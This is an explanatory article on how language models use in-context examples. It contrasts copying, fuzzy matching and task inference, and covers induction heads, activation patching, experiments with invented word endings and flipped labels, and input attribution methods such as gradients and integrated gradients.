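# How language models use in-context examples: copying, fuzzy matching, and the limits of input attribution

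## In-context learning and three ways a model could use examples

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or other context in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay unchanged. A small case is this prompt:

> dog → Hund, cat → Katze, kitten → ?

The pairs "dog → Hund" and "cat → Katze" are demonstrations, which are inputs shown with their outputs. The word "kitten" is the query, the new input the model has to answer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces in-context learning back to GPT-2 and the wide interest in it to GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

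A model could use the two demonstrations in three ways. In exact copying, it looks for an earlier string identical to the query and reproduces what followed. This fails here because "kitten" does not occur earlier in the prompt. In fuzzy matching, it finds the earlier item most like the query, "cat", and reuses its translation, "Katze". In task inference, it works out the rule the demonstrations share, translation into German, and applies it to "kitten" to produce "Kätzchen". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training and uses the demonstrations only to determine what to do with "kitten".

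*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also mentions other accounts, in which the model performs something like a learning update during a single pass through its layers. On a prompt this short, such an update would probably also produce "Kätzchen", so the output would not distinguish it from task inference.

### Why accuracy seldom separates the accounts

The kitten prompt is unusual because the three accounts predict different outputs. With "cat" in place of "kitten", they all predict "Katze". The same problem is less obvious in sentiment classification. If one demonstration labels "a wonderful film" as positive and the query is "a marvellous picture", copying the label of the nearest demonstration and working out the rule both give "positive". Yang and colleagues argue that these uses of the prompt predict the same output in ordinary evaluations, so a correct answer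 shows that the context was useful but not how the model used it.

One remedy is to pick tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, adopt a distinction between extractive tasks, where the model picks the answer out of the input, and abstractive tasks, where it produces something new, such as the capital of a given country. But if an abstractive task has few possible answers, the right one often appears among the demonstrations by chance. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and tested it on 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each. It scored 20.6%, which fell to 15.1% when they chose only demonstrations whose answers differed from the query's. On the three tasks that involve whole sentences, its score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

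Copying may not explain all of that drop. When there are only a few labels, leaving the right one out of the examples also removes the evidence that it is a permitted answer, and knowing the permitted answers is a large part of many tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a distinction that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023, between recognising the set of labels and learning which label goes with which input. A model could recognise the labels, guess from its training which one fits each input, and score fairly well with little use of the individual example pairs.

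Wrong answers are also ambiguous. A model that answers "Katze" for "kitten" may be fuzzy matching, or it may have correctly inferred the translation task but have weak German. One output on one prompt is therefore little evidence of how the model used the examples.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Studying the computation between prompt and output can reveal more. These language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately.

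Both blocks add their output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since every later layer can read what an earlier layer wrote. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

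An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query vector at the current position and the key vectors at the available positions together determine where the head reads. The value vectors hold what it reads there. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

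Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the query, key and value vectors of all positions and d_k is the length of a key vector, 64 in their base model. For one position with query vector q, the weight on position j is

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d_k)

and the head's result is the sum of a_j v_j. The weights are positive and add up to 1. In a language model the sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones. The division by √d_k is there for the sake of training: if the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

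Suppose that at the end of the kitten prompt, a head has a scaled score of 3 for the position of "Katze", 1 for "Hund", and scores low enough to ignore everywhere else. The weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head passes on a mixture that is mostly "Katze". However, the score at "Katze" can depend on "cat" only if an earlier layer has already written something about "cat" into the stream at that position. Copying by match therefore takes at least two steps, and induction heads, the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small models, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

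Exact copying finds no match only if it looks for the longer string "kitten →". The last token before the answer is the arrow, which has occurred twice before, followed once by "Hund" and once by "Katze". A head that matched on the arrow alone would find both occurrences and raise the probability of both German words. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads loosely enough to cover both cases, with a match on "the current and/or recent tokens". So even a purely literal mechanism could push a model towards German animal names here, which would look a little like recognising the task.

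### How strict the match is, and what the head carries over

Elhage and colleagues rewrite a head's output at position i as Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the attention weight. The learned matrices W_V and W_O read information at the source and write it at the destination. Two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce the query and key vectors that determine the attention weights. Where a head reads and what it moves are set by different matrices, so it is better to ask separately how close a match must be and what the head moves once it has one.

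In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) survey artificial tests of copying and treat the matching rule and the requested output as separate choices. A test may require equality or only similarity, and it may ask for the token that came next or for a label or function value. They also note that a model facing new input–output pairs in every prompt can sometimes copy the output of the nearest input as a best guess, such as "Katze" for "kitten".

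The carried content can be a token, a meaning or a function. The demonstrations in the kitten prompt give the following combinations.

| What the head carries over | Identical match (query "cat") | Similar match (query "kitten") |
|---|---|---|
| The output token | Katze | Katze |
| The meaning of the output | Katze, or another word for a cat | Katze, or another word for a cat |
| The function from input to output | Katze | Kätzchen |

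On this view, copying and fuzzy matching are compatible, because copying describes what a head carries and fuzziness describes how it matches. A head can match loosely and copy a token verbatim, or match exactly on something trivial, such as the arrow, and carry a function from there. Because all heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, a model can use several of these combinations on one prompt, each raising the logit of a different word.

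Matching can be more or less strict because attention compares vectors by dot product, and different tokens can have similar vectors even in the input embeddings. Şahin and colleagues report that "National" with and without a leading space, two different tokens, have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in their model's input embeddings (identical directions would give 1). A mechanism that training shaped on literal repetition may therefore also tolerate some variation.

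Olsson and colleagues build this tolerance into their main hypothesis. They suggest that heads in large models complete patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. If A\* is "cat", B\* is "Katze" and A is "kitten", then "Katze" satisfies the formula, but so does "Kätzchen", because it is similar to "Katze". Fuzzy matching this loose can predict the same word as task inference. The two accounts again make different predictions when the query resembles none of the demonstrations. After the same two pairs, "bridge" should give "Brücke" if the model has inferred translation into German, but it is hard to see how fuzzy matching could produce "Brücke" as a variant of "Hund" or "Katze".

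### Two measurements with the same name

Researchers disagree about mechanisms partly because they measure two different things and call both in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) consider the choice of measure the most important reason their results differ from earlier ones.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a given number of demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, used ten demonstrations and one query per prompt, with 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. The measure is close to what users care about, but it depends on the choice of tasks and does not show how much the demonstrations contributed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA, a question-answering test, with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so the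 demonstrations added only 3.5 points.

The other measure uses ordinary text and has no demonstrations at all. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because there is more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, as their "in-context learning score". They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, one near the end of a 512-token context and one far enough in for the language and type of document to be clear, and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction so that higher is better, and they call the result the token-loss difference:

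token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.4 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

This score covers every way in which earlier text helps with later text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defends an equally broad definition, under which any nontrivial dependency within a sequence brings about some kind of in-context learning. Learning from demonstrations is then one case among others, such as following instructions or playing a role. That may well be the right way to think about the phenomenon as a whole, but such breadth is a drawback for the kitten prompt because, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, the score does not isolate any specific behaviour.

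The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy depend on different components. Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads in some runs and, in others, function vector heads, which carry an internal encoding of the task. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more, though the gap narrowed with size. Disabling function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more. Şahin and colleagues offer a likely reason. In their training text, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context, so a model could predict them by copying. When they computed the token-loss difference only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden improvement usually seen early in training disappeared. The token-loss difference therefore largely reflects how well a model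 uses repetition, and findings about it need a separate test before they can be applied to few-shot tasks.

### Ablation and activation patching

An attention head may attend mostly to "Katze" whenever a model answers "Katze", but this correlation does not show that the head supplies the answer. Later layers may not use its output, and the answer may come from another head. Input attribution, which scores how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output, does not by itself identify the component responsible. Researchers test a component by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

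Ablation disables a component to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so this may push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, and a drop in accuracy could reflect general disruption. Yin and Steinhardt therefore replace a head's output with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), which removes what was specific to the prompt and leaves the rest roughly in place.

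Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its internal states. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's state taken from the clean run. If the output is now "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

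Patching could show what information a head carries, which accuracy cannot. For the kitten prompt, a researcher would save a head's output at the end of "dog → Hund, cat → Katze, horse →" and insert it at the end of "dog → chien, cat → chat, kitten →", where the correct answer is the French "chaton". If the model then outputs "Pferd", the head was carrying a finished answer. If it outputs "Katze" or "Hund", the head was carrying a copied word. If it outputs "Kätzchen", which appears in neither prompt, the head was carrying the instruction "into German", which the model applied to "kitten" from the second prompt.

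*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether the state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. These tests can give different results. If an answer needs heads A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover it, but corrupting A alone removes it. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This does not follow, because the model may have needed that state together with another one.

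Redundancy also distorts ablations. Some heads have little effect until another head is ablated, then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looks much less important than it is. The choice of corrupted prompt can matter just as much. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts in GPT-2 XL either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping them for similar words. The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise, and the peak that earlier work had emphasised was hardly visible with swapped words. They recommend swapping because it keeps the input similar to the text the model normally processes.

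Yin and Steinhardt found that the strongest function vector heads, which encode the task, mostly rank around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads for induction, and vice versa. An experimenter who disables induction heads may therefore also disable some function vector heads and wrongly attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of copying. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of one kind while disabling the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

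## Prompts on which copying and rule-following give different answers

A model's answers can show whether it is copying examples or following a rule when the two would produce different answers. The kitten prompt only partly meets this condition, because a model might also answer "Katze" if its German is weak. Yang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by inventing a small language for every prompt, so the prompt contains everything the model needs to answer correctly and vocabulary from training doesn't help.

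### A made-up language with one missing form

In the main example, nouns take one ending for size and another for number. The stems are nonsense words, as in Jean Berko's 1958 study of how children learn English word forms.

| One value | Two values |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | small one gib = gib-il-um |
| big trum = trum-or | small many vok = vok-il-nak |
| one fen = fen-um | big one zud = zud-or-um |
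| many pab = pab-nak | big many wug = ? |

The left column shows that "big" takes -or and "many" takes -nak, so the rule gives wug-or-nak. No line in the prompt has both endings. The closest example, which Yang and colleagues define as the one that shares the first requested value, is "big one zud = zud-or-um". Reusing its endings gives wug-or-um. The two answers differ only in the last ending, because the closest example has "one" where the query has "many". Stems, endings and the missing combination change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot rely on having learned that -nak means "many".

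"Copying" is a slightly loose word for this, since it is really fuzzy matching. The string wug-or-um is not in the prompt, so the model has to produce it by attaching old endings to a new stem.

### Measuring the preference and its source

Let p_c be the probability that the model gives to the copied form and p_r the probability of the form that follows the rule. Yang and colleagues compute

m = log p_r − log p_c

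P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

If the copied form is four times as probable as the rule form, P(copy) is 0.8 and m is −1.39 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Both measures ignore every other output, so a model could have a low P(copy) and still hardly ever write wug-or-nak. Two further measures address this. Four-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the rule form is more probable than all three other combinations of endings (chance is 25%). Exact generation is the share on which the model writes the rule form without being given candidates.

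To find out which part of the prompt drives the choice, Yang and colleagues stop the answer position from attending to particular tokens, leave the text itself in place, and compute m again. They do this once for the conflicting ending in the closest example (-um) and once for the requested value in the query ("many"). The difference between the sizes of the two effects, averaged over prompts, is

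D = mean of |Δm(closest ending)| − |Δm(requested value)|

D is positive when the closest ending influences the choice more than the requested value does, and negative when it has less influence. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, blocking the closest ending changed m by 0.87 nats and blocking the requested value changed it by 10.41, so D was −9.54. In Pythia-2.8B, D was +2.38. Low-precision arithmetic inflated the Pythia values, in one case to about double, but recomputing them at higher precision didn't change any of their signs.

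Blocking removes only the direct route from "many" to the answer position. Earlier layers may already have moved information about "many" to the position of "wug", and that information can still reach the answer position from there. A small effect would therefore be weak evidence that the model ignored "many".

### Seventeen models

Six of the 17 models gave the copied form at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability, and five of those six are from Pythia, a family of open research models. Eight models gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between.

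| Model | P(copy) | Rule form ranks first of four | Model writes the rule form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size does not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copies and Qwen3-1.7B, with a seventh of its parameters, composes. But size does seem to matter within some families. P(copy) is 0.50, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.00 across the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, and Qwen2.5 shows a similar decline. The Pythia models show no such decline. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is few by recent standards, but short training is not the whole explanation, since OLMoE-1B-7B still favoured the copied form after 5 trillion tokens.

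The last column of the table understates what some models can do. OLMo-2-7B wrote the full rule form on 30% of prompts, stopped after a single ending on another 63%, and wrote the copied form on only 4%.

Several controls support the view that the closest example causes the preference. When Yang and colleagues deleted it, m in Pythia-2.8B rose by 3.30 nats, enough to make the model favour the rule form, while deleting unrelated lines changed m by 0.05. The models kept roughly the same order when arbitrary codes replaced the endings, and also on real Southern Quechua nouns, which combine a possessor ending with a case ending, as long as each ending was a separate token. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often fuses the stem's last vowel with the first ending, the rule form ranked first on only 42% of prompts for Qwen3-8B and on 10% or fewer for eight other models. A model's apparent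 failure to follow a rule may therefore result from how the tokenizer splits the words.

The Quechua results also cast some doubt on the idea that each query has one closest example. An example in the prompt can share either the possessor or the case with the query, and the models did not consistently favour examples that shared the possessor. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards combinations already shown in the prompt.

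Activation patching suggests that the Pythia models, which copy, do register the value the query requests and can use it to retrieve a combination shown in the prompt, but seldom to build a new one. Yang and colleagues ran each model on a prompt that requested the other value (for example, "many" instead of "one"), took the internal state at that word, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The Pythia models switched to the new combination on 59% to 69% of prompts when the prompt had shown it, but wrote its full form on at most 8% when the prompt had not. The models that compose wrote the full form of these unseen combinations on 26% (OLMo-2-7B) to 91% (Qwen3-8B) of prompts.

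### When the change happens in training

OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, so Yang and colleagues could run the same prompts at each stage. Early on, the closest ending controlled the choice. D changed from positive to negative between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, which means that the requested value now controlled the choice instead. Four-choice accuracy was still below chance at that stage. The right answer is the only one of the four combinations that the prompt does not show, so a model that favors combinations from the prompt does worse than random guessing.

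Accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. In free generation, the model took about 3.6 trillion tokens to produce the rule form on even 15% of prompts. It had mastered the separate parts long before, reproducing the new stem by 11 billion tokens and choosing the right ending for either value on its own by 338 billion.

In two other training runs, OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1-1T, control also changed before accuracy rose. OLMo-2-13B changed back and forth before it settled. In the older OLMo-7B-0424, D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, well after accuracy had passed chance. When codes replaced the endings, the two changes in OLMo-2-7B came at about the same time, near 150 billion tokens. The order therefore seems common in pretraining for this task, but not universal.

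The order also doesn't hold when a model is trained directly on the task. Pythia-1.4B, which strongly favoured copying before fine-tuning, got above 90% four-choice accuracy within 50 steps of fine-tuning on such prompts. Its accuracy rose when D changed sign or slightly before. A model of that size can evidently do the task, so its preference for copying comes from its earlier training.

### Suppressing copying, and practising the alternative

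A model that copies might also have the right answer available but give the copied one more weight. Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M. They picked the ten attention heads that contributed most directly to the copied answer and continued training for about a billion tokens with a penalty on those heads' attention to the closest ending. That attention fell from about a third of the total to less than 1%. In two runs P(copy) ended at 0.56 and 0.57, so the candidates were nearly equally likely, but the model never wrote the rule form. The same penalty on ten random heads had no comparable effect.

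This is good evidence that weakening the copying heads does not create the missing answer. It is weaker evidence about copying as a whole, because D stayed positive in both runs, so the closest ending must still have influenced the choice by other routes. Another of their experiments gave a more mixed result. In Pythia-2.8B, they replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from other prompts. The model then chose the right second ending 49% of the time instead of 18% when given the stem and first ending, and wrote the whole form correctly on 11% of prompts instead of 5%. Copying apparently suppressed some knowledge of the ending, but little ability to assemble the word.

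Training on synthetic documents that define endings and then use them worked much better. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B on a further billion tokens, with these documents replacing 3% of the text. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to almost zero within the first 50 million tokens, and by the end the model wrote the rule form on 99.4% of prompts. That share was 1.3% after training with ordinary text, and also 1.3% with natural passages that define a term and use it later.

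The model did not need to be trained on missing combinations. One comparison, with a 360-million-parameter model, used training documents that showed every requested combination on another stem. A model could in principle answer these by finding the line with the same two values and copying both endings, yet training on them worked nearly as well as training on documents that left a combination out. Exact generation reached 65% and 77% in two runs with every combination shown, against 71% and 84% with one left out.

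However, the models learned a narrow skill. Yang and colleagues trained small add-on weights for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of document. All five reached at least 91% exact generation, but none met the criterion for transfer to other tests of combining known parts. OLMo-2-7B got worse at SCAN, a test in which models translate simple commands into sequences of actions.

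### Earlier tests with wrong labels

Before anyone built prompts like these, researchers altered the labels in ordinary classification tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations with randomly drawn labels. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets. Each model made predictions both from the probability of a label given the text (the direct method) and from the probability of the text given a label (the channel method).

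Giving the demonstrations random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels were usually far better than no demonstrations, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from another source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method.

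Neither copying nor rule-following explains these results well. A model that copied the label of a similar demonstration would be wrong whenever that label was wrong, and so would a model that worked out the rule from the pairs. Min and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations mainly show what the texts, labels and format look like, and that the model already learned how the labels fit the texts during training. This is quite plausible for "positive" and "negative", since any model trained on the web has been trained on text where those words appear next to film reviews.

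But randomly chosen demonstrations are rarely very similar to the query, so the models had little to copy from. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) chose the demonstrations nearest to the query instead, and random labels did much more harm. In one example, the query is a review of a music player that is "not worth the price". A demonstration with almost the same complaint is labeled "great", and the model answers "great". Changing that label to "terrible" changes the answer too.

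They then put the query among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. When the label was right, GPT-J gave the same label 90.8% of the time. When it was wrong, GPT-J still repeated it 73.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX repeated it 81.7% of the time. GPT-J normally got about 84% of these reviews right with 16 demonstrations, so without copying it should choose the wrong label only about one time in six. Copying can therefore override the answer a model would otherwise give, at least when the match is exact.

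Lyu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the effect. They retrieved sentences similar to the query from a large body of text and gave them random labels. With these demonstrations, GPT-J scored 62.1% on the product reviews, compared with 73.2% with no demonstrations. When they instead used the sentences next to the retrieved ones and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", the score rose to 80.1%. If the synonyms contributed to that gain, the model had partly been copying the label word itself rather than its meaning.

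### Exchanged and invented labels

A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, showed that wrong labels have a large effect on some models. They swapped the labels, so that every positive demonstration was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", and scored the answers against the true labels. Accuracy stays above 50% if a model ignores the swapped labels and falls below 50% if it follows them. With 16 demonstrations per class, accuracy averaged over six two-class datasets fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Accuracy for the GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance, which fits what Min and colleagues had found for them.

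Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, made models less likely to follow exchanged labels. PaLM, a Google model, scored as low as 31% with exchanged labels, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise reports that when a model had done better than guessing with the normal labels, exchanging them usually made its performance significantly worse.

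Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection to the texts. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy with these invented labels by 9.6 points across six datasets.

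Results like these show that large models use the pairing of texts and labels, but they don't show how. If every demonstration has the wrong label, a model that copies the nearest one will score below 50%, and so will a model that has inferred a reversed rule. Using "foo" and "bar" as labels doesn't distinguish the two either. Exchanged labels test whether a model relies on prior knowledge or uses the demonstrations, while Yang and colleagues' endings test whether it uses them by copying or by following a rule.

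Recent small models still have trouble with such labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of exercises in which a passage defines a label or term and a question depends on that definition. Compared with training on the original documents, this raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on TREC, a question-classification test, and by 17.2 on DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries. The larger SmolLM3-3B gained 14.4 points on TREC. The exercises did not change the smaller model's performance on the made-up endings. Training on the synthetic documents did teach it the endings, but slightly lowered its accuracy with exchanged labels on a test of film reviews. A model can therefore learn to follow a new label without learning to combine two new endings, or the reverse, even though the two skills look similar.

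### Nearest neighbours and Boolean functions

Boolean functions provide exact cases where copying the most similar example and following the rule give different answers. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, gave models strings of 0s and 1s, each with the output of an unknown function. Some of these functions were conjunctions, which output 1 only if certain bits have certain values. Suppose the examples are 111100 → 1, 110011 → 1, 011111 → 0 and 101111 → 0. The only conjunction that fits them all is "the first two bits are both 1", so the answer for 111111 is 1. But the two most similar examples, 011111 and 101111, each differ from 111111 by one bit and have the output 0, so copying either one would give 0.

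Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled a new function for each prompt and compared the models' accuracy with that of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which always gives the output of the most similar example. LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did at least as well as this baseline on strings of up to seven bits. At 15 bits, only GPT-4 was still slightly ahead.

Matching the baseline's accuracy does not show that a model uses the same method. Two procedures can make the same number of mistakes on different strings, so telling them apart would take queries on which they disagree, such as 111111. There are also only 128 possible seven-bit strings, so a long prompt may well contain the query or a string very close to it.

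GPT-2 provides better evidence that a language model can do nearest-neighbour matching. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze its weights, trained only new input and output layers, and gave it a task in which the nearest earlier bit string determines the label. The model became almost perfectly accurate, and some of its attention heads attended to the nearest neighbour's label. The same architecture with random weights stayed close to chance, so the ability seems to come from training on text. But the new input layer may have helped by arranging the bit strings so that an existing head could compare them.

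Transformers can also learn to use more than similarity when they are trained on tasks that require it. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models from scratch on conjunctions of 28 bits, and these reached 100% accuracy after 69 examples, compared with 81.3% for the nearest-neighbour procedure. But on parity functions, which depend on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, the transformers did no better than guessing. For parity over two of ten bits, nearest neighbour scored 81.7% and the transformer 53.7%.

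### Copying random tokens

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested how far exact copying, the simplest case, behaves like a rule. For each task they ran 1,000 prompts built from random tokens, which cannot have appeared in training in that order. In the basic task, a random sequence occurs twice, and the model must supply the token that followed it the first time. Every Pythia model from 410 million parameters up scored at least 93%, so memorised text cannot explain the results.

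However, copying was less accurate for rarer tokens. A rule of the form "find the earlier occurrence and repeat what came next" should work for any token, as Olsson and colleagues had claimed for induction heads. Niu and colleagues used a token's index in the vocabulary as a rough guide to its frequency, since tokenizers tend to give common tokens low numbers. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between index and accuracy was −0.76. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm.

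The second half of that conclusion depends on what one expects of an algorithm inside a neural network. A head that copies by comparing vectors will make more mistakes on rare tokens if training has given it poor vectors for them, even if it carries out the same steps every time. The correlation does rule out a mechanism that works equally well on all tokens, but it is compatible with a copying mechanism that gets bad inputs.

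Their harder tasks are more relevant to rule-following. In one, each demonstration is a list of four random tokens followed by the token at a fixed position in that list, and the model has to give the token at the same position in a new list. The answer is always in the query, so the difficulty is working out which token to copy. These are the results for the newer Llama-3.1-8B and for Pythia-12B.

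| Position of the right token | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Random guessing among the four would give 25%, so Pythia-12B had barely learned the rule for the middle positions, and Llama-3.1-8B had learned it only modestly well. Llama was essentially perfect on the basic copying task, and much better than Pythia when random tokens interrupted the repeated sequence, scoring 93.7% against 70.7% for a gap of ten. Newer models have become more tolerant of inexact matches, but they still often fail to follow a simple rule about position. Llama-3.1-8B is small by current standards, as are all 17 models in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which have at most 13 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

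### One answer, several processes

Even when a prompt separates two predictions, each predicted answer could come from more than one process. A model could produce wug-or-nak by working out how the language forms its words and applying that rule to "wug". It could also produce the same string entirely by copying, with one small lookup that finds "big" earlier in the prompt and copies -or, and another that finds "many" and copies -nak. Blocking the word "many" would disrupt either method, so a negative D does not distinguish them.

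More than one process could also produce the copied answer. A model might write wug-or-um because it found "big one zud" and reused its endings, or because -or-um was a familiar pair and -or-nak was not. To tell these processes apart, we have to find out which parts of the prompt each component of the model reads and what it passes to the answer position.

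## What SHAP, gradients and other input attributions show about examples

Input attribution scores can show which parts of the prompt contributed to the answer, but not what the model did with them. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "cat → Katze" and "dog → Hund", and the model answers "Katze" for "kitten". If "cat → Katze" gets nearly all of the score, the model probably matched "kitten" with "cat". If "dog → Hund" scores about as high, the model may have used both pairs, perhaps to work out the task. Researchers can compute these scores for any prompt, not just specially built ones. However, attribution methods differ in what they count as a contribution.

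### Erasure and gradients

Let q(y | X) be the probability that a model gives to the answer y after the prompt X, and let x_i be the vector of the prompt's i-th token. Input erasure compares this probability with and without the token:

erasure(i) = q(y | X) − q(y | X without x_i)

The score measures how much less likely the answer would be if the token were missing. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested erasure and three gradient methods on demonstrations in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* To erase a token, they cut off all attention to it in every layer, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. This removes more than Yang and colleagues did with their made-up endings, where they blocked only the direct route to the answer position.

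Erasure needs a new run of the model for every token or demonstration. Gradients are cheaper, because a single backward pass gives them for all tokens at once. The gradient g_i = ∂q(y | X)/∂x_i shows how fast the probability changes as each number in the token's vector changes. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of those rates:

gradient norm(i) = Σ_k |g_ik|

It measures how sensitive the answer is to a very small change in the token's vector. It has no sign, so a demonstration that pushed the model away from its answer can score as high as one that supported it. Input times gradient does have a sign:

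input × gradient(i) = g_i · x_i

This estimates how much the probability would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the probability fell at a constant rate as the vector shrank.

Both scores describe the model only at the prompt as it stands. A model with more evidence than it needs may not react to a small change in any one token, so the gradient can be near zero even for the tokens that settled the answer. Integrated gradients get around this by starting from a baseline prompt X′, often one in which every vector is zero, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real prompt:

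IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂q(y | X′ + α(X − X′))/∂x_i dα

In integrated gradients, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for a baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, presents this as the method's main advantage. Each score is a token's share of that difference, so the scores change with the baseline.

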